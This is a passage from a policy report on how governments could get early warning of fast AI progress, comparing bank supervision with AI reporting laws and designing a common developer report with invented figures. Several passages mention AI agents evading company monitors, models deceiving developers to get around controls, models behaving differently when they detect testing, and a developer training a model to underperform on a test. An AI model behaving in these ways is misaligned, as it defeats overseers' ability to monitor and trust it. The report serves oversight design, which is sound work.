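Examiners also made the accounts more accurate. When examiners find losses that a bank hasn't recorded, they make the bank record them, and the corrected figures go into the model. Cole and Gunther think this helps explain why the accounts did almost as well as fresh ratings. Gunther and Moore (2002), in *Loss underreporting and the auditing role of bank exams*, compared banks' original accounts with later revisions and found that banks were more likely to underreport losses when they were performing badly. Examinations led to corrections even at highly rated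 banks whose problems were only beginning. *Financial statements and reality* also found that banks with new difficulties often underreported them significantly, whether on purpose or not.

An examiner's private knowledge also lasts longer than the 1995 results suggest. Hirtle and Lopez (1999), in *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations*, found that the private findings of one examination were of some use in judging a bank's current condition, beyond what its filed accounts showed, for between six and twelve quarters. They were useful for less time at troubled banks and when the whole industry was in difficulty. This is compatible with the 1995 results because an old rating can be a worse guide than new accounts and still add something to them, so supervisors do best with both.

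### Where AI developers differ from banks

Cole and Gunther could work out which accounting figures helped predict bank failures because hundreds of banks had failed. They say that a model of this kind typically needs 50 to 100 failures. There is no comparable set of AI catastrophes. Analysts can see that an AI company's scores are rising faster than before, but they can't calculate from past cases how much this raises the chance of a disaster.

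Missing 12% of bank failures may be tolerable when deposit insurance protects customers and the banks are mostly small, but missing one dangerous AI model could be far worse. There are also so few AI developers that a government can inspect all of them, whereas bank supervisors had to choose which of thousands of banks to inspect.

Banks also report under common accounting rules. Trouble at a bank often appears gradually, as more borrowers fall behind on their loans, whereas a new ability in an AI model may not affect any figure on the form. Cole and Gunther noted that even in banking, models based on accounts are poor at detecting new kinds of trouble that haven't yet reached the accounts, and that examiners are more likely to notice them. This reason for inspection is stronger in AI, because governments most want to hear about new kinds of trouble there.

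The evidence on timing probably applies to AI, although the right interval is unknown. A bank rating was out of date within about three quarters, and frontier models change faster than most banks. Annual inspections of a frontier developer would be too infrequent unless something else kept the information current.

### Which questions each method can answer

| Question | Best source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
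| Is the whole field speeding up, and who is ahead? | Reports | Analysts need the same figures from every developer for the same date |
| Has one company changed pace? | Reports, then inspection | Internal scores show the change, and inspectors check that the tests stayed the same |
| What caused the change? | Inspection | The answer depends on internal records and interviews |
| Could agents evade the company's monitoring? | Inspection | The company may not know its own weaknesses |
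| Does a model have a particular dangerous ability? | An immediate report, then outside testing | The developer sees the result first, and an outsider can repeat the test |

Reports would have some value even if no inspector checked them, but how much depends on the figure. Outsiders can rerun many of the tests on a released model, so a company that exaggerated its scores would risk embarrassment. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computing and its allocation among the things outsiders could verify now or soon, and says that self-reporting doesn't replace outside verification. Readers mostly have to trust the company on internal models' scores, the rate at which monitors catch misbehaviour, and the share of research that AI leads.

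The banking studies suggest that this trust is least justified when a company has something to hide. An unchecked report is therefore more convincing when it goes against the company's interests. A developer has little reason to invent a report that its agents evaded a monitor, for example. A report of no incidents is much weaker evidence, because the developer may have missed some or described them as something else. Capability figures are harder to interpret, because a company may want to impress investors with fast progress and also persuade a regulator that its models are still below a threshold.

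## What the law now makes developers report

The law requires banks to file their accounts on standard forms. Reporting laws for AI developers are much newer. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, California's and South Korea's laws followed in January 2026, and New York's starts on 1 January 2027. Developers have also made voluntary agreements with the White House, and members of Congress have proposed several bills, none of which has become law.

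### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Because developers plan their use of chips in advance, they should estimate a model's compute before the main pretraining run begins, according to the Commission's guidelines of July 2025. The estimate can be off by up to 30%, and it should include the compute used to generate synthetic training data. The Commission has to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but the notifications are confidential.

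Developers also have to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. It includes the model's design, number of parameters, training compute, training time and energy use. For models with systemic risk, it also includes the developer's tests and their results. The public gets only a summary of the training data.

If one of these higher-risk models causes a serious incident, the developer must tell the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines serious incidents by the harm they do, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

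Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code's Model Documentation Form is the closest that any law or code has come to a common form. Every signatory fills in the same fields, including training compute and how the company calculated it.

The safety chapter is looser, because each signatory chooses most of its own tests and defines its own levels of risk. By the time it releases a model, the signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report with its test results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models. It publishes a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk.

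Two lesser-known parts of the code concern future risks. Each signatory has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached. It also has to describe in its Model Report discoveries that could change the risks across the field, such as a new way of improving capabilities or a design that needs far less compute. The methods behind the first reasoning models would have qualified. But the Model Report isn't due until release, by which time the developer may have been using such a method for months.

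The code also sets deadlines for a first incident report. A signatory has 2 days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days after a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, 10 days after a death and 15 days after other serious harm.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing models and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act is weakest on internal use. It exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and its preamble leaves out most models that a company uses only for internal processes. A company could therefore use a model to build its successor without reporting it to the AI Office.

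### California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework and update it every year, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) explains. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and describes how far outside evaluators were involved. By Anthropic's own count, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fall below 10²⁶ FLOP, so the law doesn't require a transparency report for them.

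Developers must report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the law lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe, but one is closer to a near miss. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

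SB 53 also covers models that the public can't use yet. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose, large developers send the same office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The public doesn't see these summaries or the incident reports, because the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts both from California's public records law. The office can share incident reports with the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risk to trade secrets and security. From 2027, it will publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year.

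The summaries of internal risk are the most promising part of the law for early warning, but SB 53 doesn't specify what a company has to measure. Each developer must follow its own framework, which can commit it to very little. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that the California Legislature (2025) lists among the bill's sponsors, complained that this framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz. Flexibility is a fair reason not to fix every safety procedure in a legal document, but a much weaker reason to leave out figures, because a company can change its procedures and still report the same measurements.

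Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes. The amended law borrows much of California's text, covers developers of similar size and sets similar requirements for frameworks, transparency reports and internal use. Developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois also has a frontier safety law.

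### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Developers of systems that took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train and meet some further criteria must assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life and set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents. They must submit the results to the science ministry, which decides how companies should do this. The ministry could therefore introduce a common form without new legislation. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

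China requires companies to file with the Cyberspace Administration before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The filing includes a security assessment based on a detailed national standard, so companies' results are probably more uniform in format than those American developers publish. But the tests mostly check whether a model produces forbidden content and provide little information about its skill at hacking or AI research. Companies also don't have to file for models they use only internally.

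### What developers have agreed with the White House

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary testing scheme. A developer can submit a model for evaluation and, if the model is capable enough at hacking, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark. An earlier draft had reportedly set the access period at 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports.

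The White House finalised the details in August but hadn't published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). They were still secret in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Outsiders didn't know which models the scheme covers, or whether participating developers may still share their models with foreign governments. The second question matters for Britain's AISI, which also tests models before release.

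The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the accord's statement that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time.

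The accord creates many reports, but they go to each company's own directors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. A board committee can stop a release, so it is useful to warn it about its own company, but it can't see whether a rival's scores are rising just as fast. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and they could use those meetings to choose shared measurements.

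### The bills in Congress

The main federal proposal began as the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released on 4 June 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework, disclose their risk assessments before releasing a model, and hire licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) gives the deadlines for reporting incidents as 15 days or 24 hours, the same as California's.

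Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July. Its requirements depend on the developer's size and include model cards (short public descriptions of a model), independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

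The most disputed question is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The June draft would bar states from regulating how companies build AI models for three years, though states could still regulate how people use them. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". A single national rule could make reports easier to compare than three state rules. But if Congress overrode SB 53 without requiring similar summaries of internal risk, the government would lose its only regular source of information on unreleased models.

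OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, published in June, comes closest to asking for comparable reporting. OpenAI wants CAISI, the federal testing centre, to evaluate frontier models and measure recursive self-improvement, and it also calls for comparable transparency reports. In a commentary, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the plan reads like a list of duties but is really a sequence of steps, some of which depend on others that OpenAI doesn't mention. The objection is sensible, because a law can't make reports comparable until somebody has decided which tests they should include.

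Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released an outline in October that also includes disclosure requirements. She would rely on technical standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose guidance is usually voluntary. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* supports that approach as more flexible but lists as a drawback that the outline doesn't deal with conflicting state laws.

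### Amodei's principles for legislation

On 30 November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for a federal law. The first would require a risk assessment before a company trains a new frontier model, uses it internally or releases it. Companies would have to disclose serious incidents publicly but could limit sensitive material to independent evaluators or regulators, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Another principle might make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports. The wait would give a government time to read a report on the new model before the company used it to develop the next one.

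Amodei wants federal law to mainly set minimum requirements, so that states can go further in most areas. Anthropic had earlier shared a draft bill with Congress that would have preempted significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz, who covered the draft when it leaked, didn't think it was clearly better than passing no bill.

Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk assessments but doubts that lawmakers can specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. He cites Anthropic's separate framework for SB 53 as evidence that companies will write one document for the law and another that they take seriously. This problem applies mainly to written assessments, where a company can describe the same evidence in reassuring or alarming terms. A score on a fixed test is harder to slant, although a company can still train its model for the test.

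Hot Air, which opposes the plan, objects that the outside evaluators would come from a network with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Conflicts of interest are a reasonable concern when so few people have the necessary expertise, and they are a reason to send the underlying figures to a government office, where other analysts can check an evaluator's conclusions.

The November elections made a federal law more likely, but the new Congress would still have to pass a bill that could survive a presidential veto, as the Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* notes.

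### The regimes side by side

The last column lists the duties that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors have described.

| | EU AI Act and code | California and New York | South Korea | White House accord and testing | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; the code is voluntary | Law; New York's starts in January 2027 | Law | Agreed, voluntary | Proposed |
| Compute | Notice at 10²⁵ FLOP; total on request | Decides who is covered | Decides who is covered | No figure | Not a listed duty |
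| Capability scores | Developer's own tests, by release | Summary of developer's own assessment, at release | Part of developer's own assessment | Classified hacking test before release | Model cards |
| Internal models | Mostly exempt until release | Summary of risks, usually every three months | No separate report | Reports to the company's board | Not a listed duty |
| Research automation | One possible source of risk; no set figure | No set figure | No set figure | No set figure | Not a listed duty |
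| Incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Developer needs a response system | Company fixes problems; no public report | Reports to be required |
| Format | Common form for documentation, free text for safety | Free text | Ministry decides | No common method | Uniform national standards |

### How much warning the duties give

Suppose Alder, the invented company from earlier, is large enough for every duty to apply, has signed the EU code and takes part in the White House scheme. It trains a model on the 50,000 chips from the earlier example. The run passes 10²⁵ FLOP on day 6 and 10²⁶ FLOP on day 58, and ends on day 90. Alder's staff start using the model on day 120, and customers get it on day 210.

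The Commission would be the first to learn of the model. Even if Alder noticed only on day 6 that it had passed the threshold, it would have to notify the Commission by day 20, more than six months before release. But Alder only has to show that the model meets the threshold, and the finished run is about 16 times the threshold. Unless the Commission asks for the planned total, it may not be able to tell an ordinary run from an exceptional one.

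California might be the next to be told about the model. If Alder sent its last quarterly summary on day 119, the next would be due around day 210, so the model could be in internal use for three months before the state received anything about it. Federal testers would get access on day 180 at the earliest, and the EU's Model Report and California's transparency report wouldn't be due until day 210. Alder could have tested the model before its staff began using it, but no law would make it hand over a capability score in the first 90 days of internal use unless a regulator asked for one.

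Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 would have been hard to detect from these reports for the same reason. A summary under SB 53 might have mentioned the faster pace, but the law didn't require index scores for unreleased models, and outside researchers couldn't have read the summary.

Today, a government could compare training compute across companies more easily than any other figure, because the EU has both a definition and a form for it. The best comparison of capabilities may come from the White House's classified benchmark. If government testers run the same hacking test on every company's model in the same way, most of the differences that made Alder's and Birch's scores incomparable disappear. But companies can opt out, the test covers only hacking, and the public doesn't see the results.

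Incident reports under the EU code and California's SB 53 are less comparable than they look. A signatory of the EU code has five days to report the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody is hurt. SB 53 counts such a theft as an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so the same company could report one incident to the EU and none to California. Neither law makes developers report how many actions their agents take, so analysts can't turn incident counts into rates.

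Companies can still choose most of their own measures of capabilities and of risks from internal use. Lawmakers had good reason to allow this, since tests become outdated within months. A benchmark named in a 2025 statute would now give scores that hardly distinguish one frontier model from another. But a law could let an agency choose and update the tests, much as South Korea's law lets the ministry decide how companies submit their results. The EU could do much of this without a new law by adding a few shared tests to the code's Model Report and asking for results when a company's staff start using a model.

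## Designing a common report

If lawmakers let an agency choose the measurements, the agency would still have to design the form. The example below is a filing by Alder, the invented developer, with invented numbers. Alder submits it on 18 May 2027, two weeks after its staff first use the model.

| Field | Alder's entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | ALD-0417, saved copy of 4 May 2027; new pretraining run; unreleased; in internal use since 4 May |
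| Training compute | Pretraining 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP (50,000 chips, 4 January to 4 April); reinforcement learning 5 × 10²⁵ (same chips, 4 April to 4 May); generating training data 1 × 10²⁵; total 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Common tests, version 3 | Standard setup 61% (57% to 65%); Alder's best setup 74%; two reference models in the standard setup 44% and 52% |
| Pretraining loss | 0.289 bits per byte on shared code, 0.56 on shared prose |
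| Research automation, January to March | AI led 31% of the work on a shared task list; agents alone completed 35% of 200 four-to-eight-hour tasks drawn at random from Alder's research |
| Incidents, January to March | 12 in 2 billion agent actions (0.006 per million), 9 of them near misses; monitor caught 91% of staged cases |
| Forecast | Next run starts in August with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP; expected standard score 70% to 80%. Forecast for ALD-0417, made in December 2026: 50% to 58% |

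### Why these fields

The identifier is a code tied to one saved copy of a model, so that readers can match figures from different publications, which they often can't do now. Anthropic's loss chart of December 2026 ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November, labelled only "internal models", according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. A month earlier, METR had published scores for a Model 2, a Model 3 and a Model 4, and outsiders have to guess which models appear in both. The identifier also needs the date training finished. Cotra and Denain plotted OpenAI's losses against release dates, which an unreleased model doesn't have, and left the company's one internal model out of their trend lines.

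Listing compute by stage helps analysts see where a jump in ability came from. Anthropic gives a similar reason for measuring how it divides its computing power, which is to relate what goes into a model to what comes out (Infobae, *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo*, 2026). In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a log that could produce such figures. Each company would record every job on its chips, with the hours, chip type, owner, code and data. It would also convert all its chips to one unit and publish the conversion rates. Dean and Larsen designed the log to verify a slowdown, but it would work equally well for routine reporting.

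Alder reports two test scores, one that analysts can compare with Birch's and one that is closer to what a determined attacker could get out of the model. A fixed list of tests also prevents selective reporting. Understanding AI recounts that companies stopped publishing scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, once the scores stopped rising. They had a good reason, since errors in about 6.5% of the questions keep honest scores below roughly 93%. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a company dropped a test because it was no longer informative or because the company did badly on it.

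The loss figure cannot replace these scores. Kaplan, quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), thinks loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound.

For research automation, Alder draws tasks at random from its own research instead of counting only the ones that staff chose to delegate. This uses extra compute, and with 200 tasks the result has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, but it removes the main distortion in OpenAI's success rates. It also provides evidence from real work alongside the benchmark scores. The think tank IFP would ask for more, including how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI and how often people review each type of task. Companies have no shared way of deciding who designed an experiment, so that question is better suited to an inspector than to a form.

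Near misses belong in the incident count because they are more common than disasters and can give earlier warning. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports in 2024, but they covered only tangible harm from released systems (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, 2024). Counting incidents in real use also helps check artificial tests, which can overstate or understate risk. In a study described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, some models often reasoned about how they were being tested, and these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking them.

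The forecast is the only field about a model that doesn't exist yet. Well-informed outsiders can be badly wrong about the pace inside a company. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Greenblatt had expected research to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. A developer, though, can base its forecast on small trial runs that nobody else sees. It could give a range so wide that the result is sure to fall inside it, so the form should set the range's confidence level (80% here) and show the previous forecast beside the result. ALD-0417 scored 61%, above the forecast range of 50% to 58%. One miss proves little, but if Birch's latest model had also scored above its forecast range, a government would have reason to suspect that progress had sped up.

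### Fixed dates or events

Fixed reporting dates, such as the end of each quarter, give analysts every developer's figures for the same day and make a missing form obvious. The disadvantage is that changes between dates go unreported until the next one. Dean and Larsen suggest a compute disclosure every two weeks, which a company could compile largely from its logs, but repeating a full set of tests that often would be expensive.

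Developers can instead file reports at set stages of a model's development and release. Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a voluntary "training run report" in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, after three AI companies had promised the British government early access to their models. Companies would send increasingly complete versions before and during training, and before and after release. The government would ideally get at least a month's notice before training starts and another month before release. These stages don't include internal use, which Amodei's principles for a federal law would cover.

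Companies can interpret events to suit themselves. If a model went from ten testers to thousands of staff over several weeks, the developer would choose which day counted as first use. A capability threshold is even easier to avoid, because the developer learns that a model has crossed it only by running the test, which it can postpone. Kolt and colleagues left open the choice between dates and thresholds, and noted that thresholds may be harder to define.

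The two methods work better together. Alder could send its planned compute and forecast a month before pretraining, its loss two weeks after pretraining ends, and the test scores two weeks after anyone outside the testing team first uses the model. Every quarter, all developers would report on automation, incidents and total compute, and confirm that they had no unreported models. They would report dangerous results to the government immediately. On this timetable the government would have ALD-0417's forecast by 4 December, its loss by 18 April and its scores by 18 May. If customers got the model on day 210, as in the earlier example, the scores would arrive about 11 weeks before release.

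### Who runs the tests, and who holds the questions

Developers can test an internal model without sharing it outside the company, and they know best how to draw out its abilities, but they have a stake in the result. An outside tester would treat every company alike but might draw out fewer of an unfamiliar model's abilities and so understate the danger. Amodei wants government agencies or licensed independent organisations to do the testing, and wants a regulator to have the power to block a release, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But a government that relied only on its own testers would lose some information. Mulani and Whittlestone argue that companies' reports would include results from tests the government lacks the staff or expertise to run, and would arrive before the model was fully trained.

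It is reasonable for developers to run every test and for outsiders to repeat a random sample on the same saved copy of the model. The outsiders would also try to beat the developer's best score. If they often succeeded, Alder's 74% would be too low an estimate of what its model can do.

Keeping the common test questions secret protects them from contamination, but it also prevents other researchers from finding mistakes like those in MMLU. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because either the developer must give its model to whoever holds the questions, which it will resist, or the holder must send the questions to the developer, whose computers may record them. The holder could instead run the test on a locked machine at the developer's site, then retire some of the questions each quarter and publish them for others to check.

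A group of companies would be a poor choice to hold the test questions, because its members would be tested on them. A government testing centre has the security and legal standing, but foreign developers may not trust it. A private tester may depend on the industry for money. Splitting the questions between two holders would reduce these risks and help expose leaks. Suppose the two halves are equally hard and most developers' scores on them differ by no more than 3 points, but Birch gets 58% on one and 75% on the other. Most likely, questions from the second half have leaked to Birch.

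### What developers lose by reporting

Anthropic redacted much of METR's report because, according to McCandlish, the details were commercially sensitive and risked giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. OpenAI, by contrast, published its loss figures. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence* admits that they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but says the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs that concern.

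The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Within two weeks Anthropic had published its own loss curve. According to IT之家, McCandlish conceded that disclosing Anthropic's use of compute put it at a competitive disadvantage, but judged the matter too important to keep secret. Both companies have published their models' progress and withheld most of their methods. A common report could do the same, since almost everything in Alder's form is a result or a quantity.

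The line isn't perfect, because a result can give competitors a clue. When Anthropic disclosed that it had trained frontier models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, rivals learned that large gains in efficiency were possible and worth looking for. IFP considers such concerns manageable. It thinks most frontier companies in the United States and China already understand the industry's general technical figures, and that the public interest in company-level data on automated research outweighs commercial sensitivity. It would still make exceptions for specific breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about.

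In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) considers what sixteen companies should disclose to show that they are keeping their 2024 promise to assess risks before and during training, and how sensitive each item is. A rival could use training dates to estimate a release date and might try to release first. Compute figures reveal costs. Descriptions of training data may give away a valuable source or, as some allege, supply evidence for copyright lawsuits. The location of a computing cluster could help an attacker, but the largest clusters are becoming hard to hide from satellites. Companies have little reason to hide who their outside testers are and how many weeks those testers get, and they usually publish both after training.

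Uneven disclosure also penalises the more open companies. Naam's criticism of AI forecasts uses data from OpenAI and Google but little from Anthropic, because Anthropic hasn't released figures in the same detail. If every developer had to file the same form, none would attract criticism merely for having published more.

### Who should see what

Kolt and colleagues propose sharing different information with different recipients. Only governments would get details of how a company develops and uses its models, including its planned training runs. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts. An incident report sent to other developers would describe what went wrong but leave out the model's design, training methods, compute and data. Developers would receive this information only if they contributed their own, which would give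 them a reason to join.

They acknowledge that the categories overlap. A new way to control a model may also make it more useful, so rivals would want it for both reasons. In their biosecurity example, a test of how well a model designs experiments goes only to the government, while a test of whether it can help make a pathogen also goes to other developers and outside experts. That is a large audience for such dangerous information. It would be safer to send it first to a biosecurity agency, which could decide who else needs it.

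Applied to Alder's form, and adding on-site inspectors, the tiers might look like this:

| Information | Who sees it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Common test scores, loss, incident rates | Everyone | They reveal progress but few methods |
| Compute, dates, forecasts | Government at once, public after a delay | They reveal costs and release plans |
| Dangerous abilities, failed safeguards | Government first, then those who can act on them | Wider release could help attackers |
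| Training methods, causes of a speed-up | Inspectors at the company | Rivals could copy them |

The first row calls for more public disclosure than Kolt and colleagues proposed, because they would have kept unpublished details of capabilities within government. But Anthropic and OpenAI now publish loss figures for internal models, so keeping the rest secret would protect little.

Current practice already resembles the bottom row. When Mythos Preview improved faster than expected, Anthropic said that human research, not AI, had caused the gains. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company called its interviews with the researchers its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, and it gave outside reviewers more detail. The public then has to trust the reviewers, who need permission to say at least whether the evidence supports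 the company's claim.

Delayed publication suits figures that quickly lose their commercial value. A planned start date is little use to a rival once the model is on sale. Publishing it six months later would still let researchers check whether officials had responded sensibly. But that would be too late to serve as a warning, so the government would have to be free to issue one during the delay.

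Publishing only an industry total or average can expose a company's figures or hide important changes. If only two developers contribute to a total, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's. With five, no one learns another's exact figure, but an average can hide a sharp rise at one company. If four companies' scores rise by 8 points a year and the fifth's rises by 28, the average rises by 12, which looks like a mild acceleration everywhere. Publishing the largest rise as well would reveal the difference without naming the company.

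Removing the names also gives little protection. Soon after METR published its scores for Anthropic's unnamed models, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, compared their dates and scores with those of public models. dprkay inferred that two were other versions of models already on sale, and that Model 4 belonged to the Mythos line. These were guesses, but a competitor with more information could probably guess better. Kolt and colleagues accept that anonymity may fail in this way, and would in any case give the names to trusted government bodies.

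Whoever receives the full forms needs secure systems, technical skill, the authority to act and independence from the companies. Mulani and Whittlestone thought a policy manager and two specialists could run a British pilot, with unredacted reports restricted to a few trusted people. Three people could read the forms of five developers, but they couldn't also repeat tests and investigate discrepancies. A separate data office, somewhat like a national statistics agency, could do the calculations and pass each agency only what it needs. Holding every company's plans in one place would also make it an attractive target for spies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the US Commerce Department would receive confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, according to IFP, so an American version could start there.

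### Limits from competition law

Competition law is a smaller obstacle than companies might suggest. Belfield argues that sharing sensitive information with the public or a government shouldn't raise competition concerns. The risk arises when a few rivals exchange it privately, because knowing each other's release dates and costs could help them avoid competing. If companies do need to share something with each other, such as a security practice, Belfield would have them share only what is necessary or go through a government or another third party.

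Alder could therefore send its forecast to a government office but shouldn't email it to Birch. The data office would likewise have to keep one developer's forecasts from the others when it shares information under the reciprocity rule of Kolt and colleagues. It can warn every participant that a safeguard has failed, but it should keep start dates and planned compute confidential until they are public. Agreeing on how to calculate a figure should cause far fewer problems than exchanging the figures.

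### Catching false or flattering reports

The easiest check is to compare the fields with one another. Belfield notes that the length of a training run, its compute, the size of its data and its expected capability should be roughly in proportion. Alder's 50,000 chips, at the speed and utilisation in the earlier example, perform about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days, so the 5 × 10²⁵ reported for reinforcement learning is plausible. If Alder had reported 5 × 10²⁴, which would take the chips about three days, an analyst would ask how they were used for the other 27.

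A mismatch can occur even when a report is accurate. Alder's score would look too high for its compute if somebody had understated the compute, but also if Alder had found a much more efficient training method. Either explanation is a reason to send an inspector.

Inspectors can then randomly sample the projects that a company classifies as not making its models more capable. Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to describe about 30 of these projects, with larger ones more likely to be chosen. A sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time if 10% of the compute in that category were mislabelled (1 − 0.9³⁰), but only 45% of the time if 2% were. Sampling therefore catches large deceptions more reliably than small ones. It also requires that someone can recognise a mislabelled project from its description and that an auditor, rather than the company, draws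 the sample. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak for a company under strong pressure to cheat, but think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

Each disclosure would also state its likely error and any discrepancy the auditor couldn't resolve. A company that has to publish its likely error can't later present a rough estimate as exact.

A named executive should sign the form. Dean and Larsen recommend making the disclosure part of a company's SB 53 framework at first, then moving it to financial filings or another channel with real liability. They expect that chief executives and boards who could be punished for a false statement would order thorough internal checks. A signature gives less protection against executives who lie, or against staff who deceive them.

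Whistleblowers can help expose false figures in a common report. SB 53 protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities create a catastrophic danger or violate the law, as IFP explains. If the report is voluntary, an employee who knows that the reported monitor catch rate is false may not be able to meet either condition. If knowingly reporting a false figure were illegal, that employee would meet the second. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would strengthen protection at the federal level.

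Embedded evaluators could test a developer's safety claims without waiting for a complaint. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or falsify specific claims and publish the result. A claim such as "our monitor catches 91% of staged cases" suits this method well, because an evaluator can stage new cases and count how many the monitor catches.

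Penalties have to be large enough to deter misreporting without discouraging companies from looking for problems. Kolt and colleagues support sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, combined with legal protection for companies that report in good faith. Like Mulani and Whittlestone, they worry that a company may avoid a test if it must disclose a bad result. A fixed list of compulsory tests removes that choice for the common part of the form. For everything else, the law could stop plaintiffs from using the report itself against the company, while keeping the company liable for any harm it causes.

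### When a figure has consequences

A company can also game a measure without making a false statement. If high compute triggered a restriction, Alder might buy work from an outside supplier whose chips don't appear in its log, or describe research on new training methods as safety work. Dean and Larsen worry most about these two tactics because they can happen without explicit deception. They would have companies state that they aren't using either one. If a low incident rate won approval, Alder could investigate less. If a high test score led to delay, it could train its model to do badly on that kind of question.

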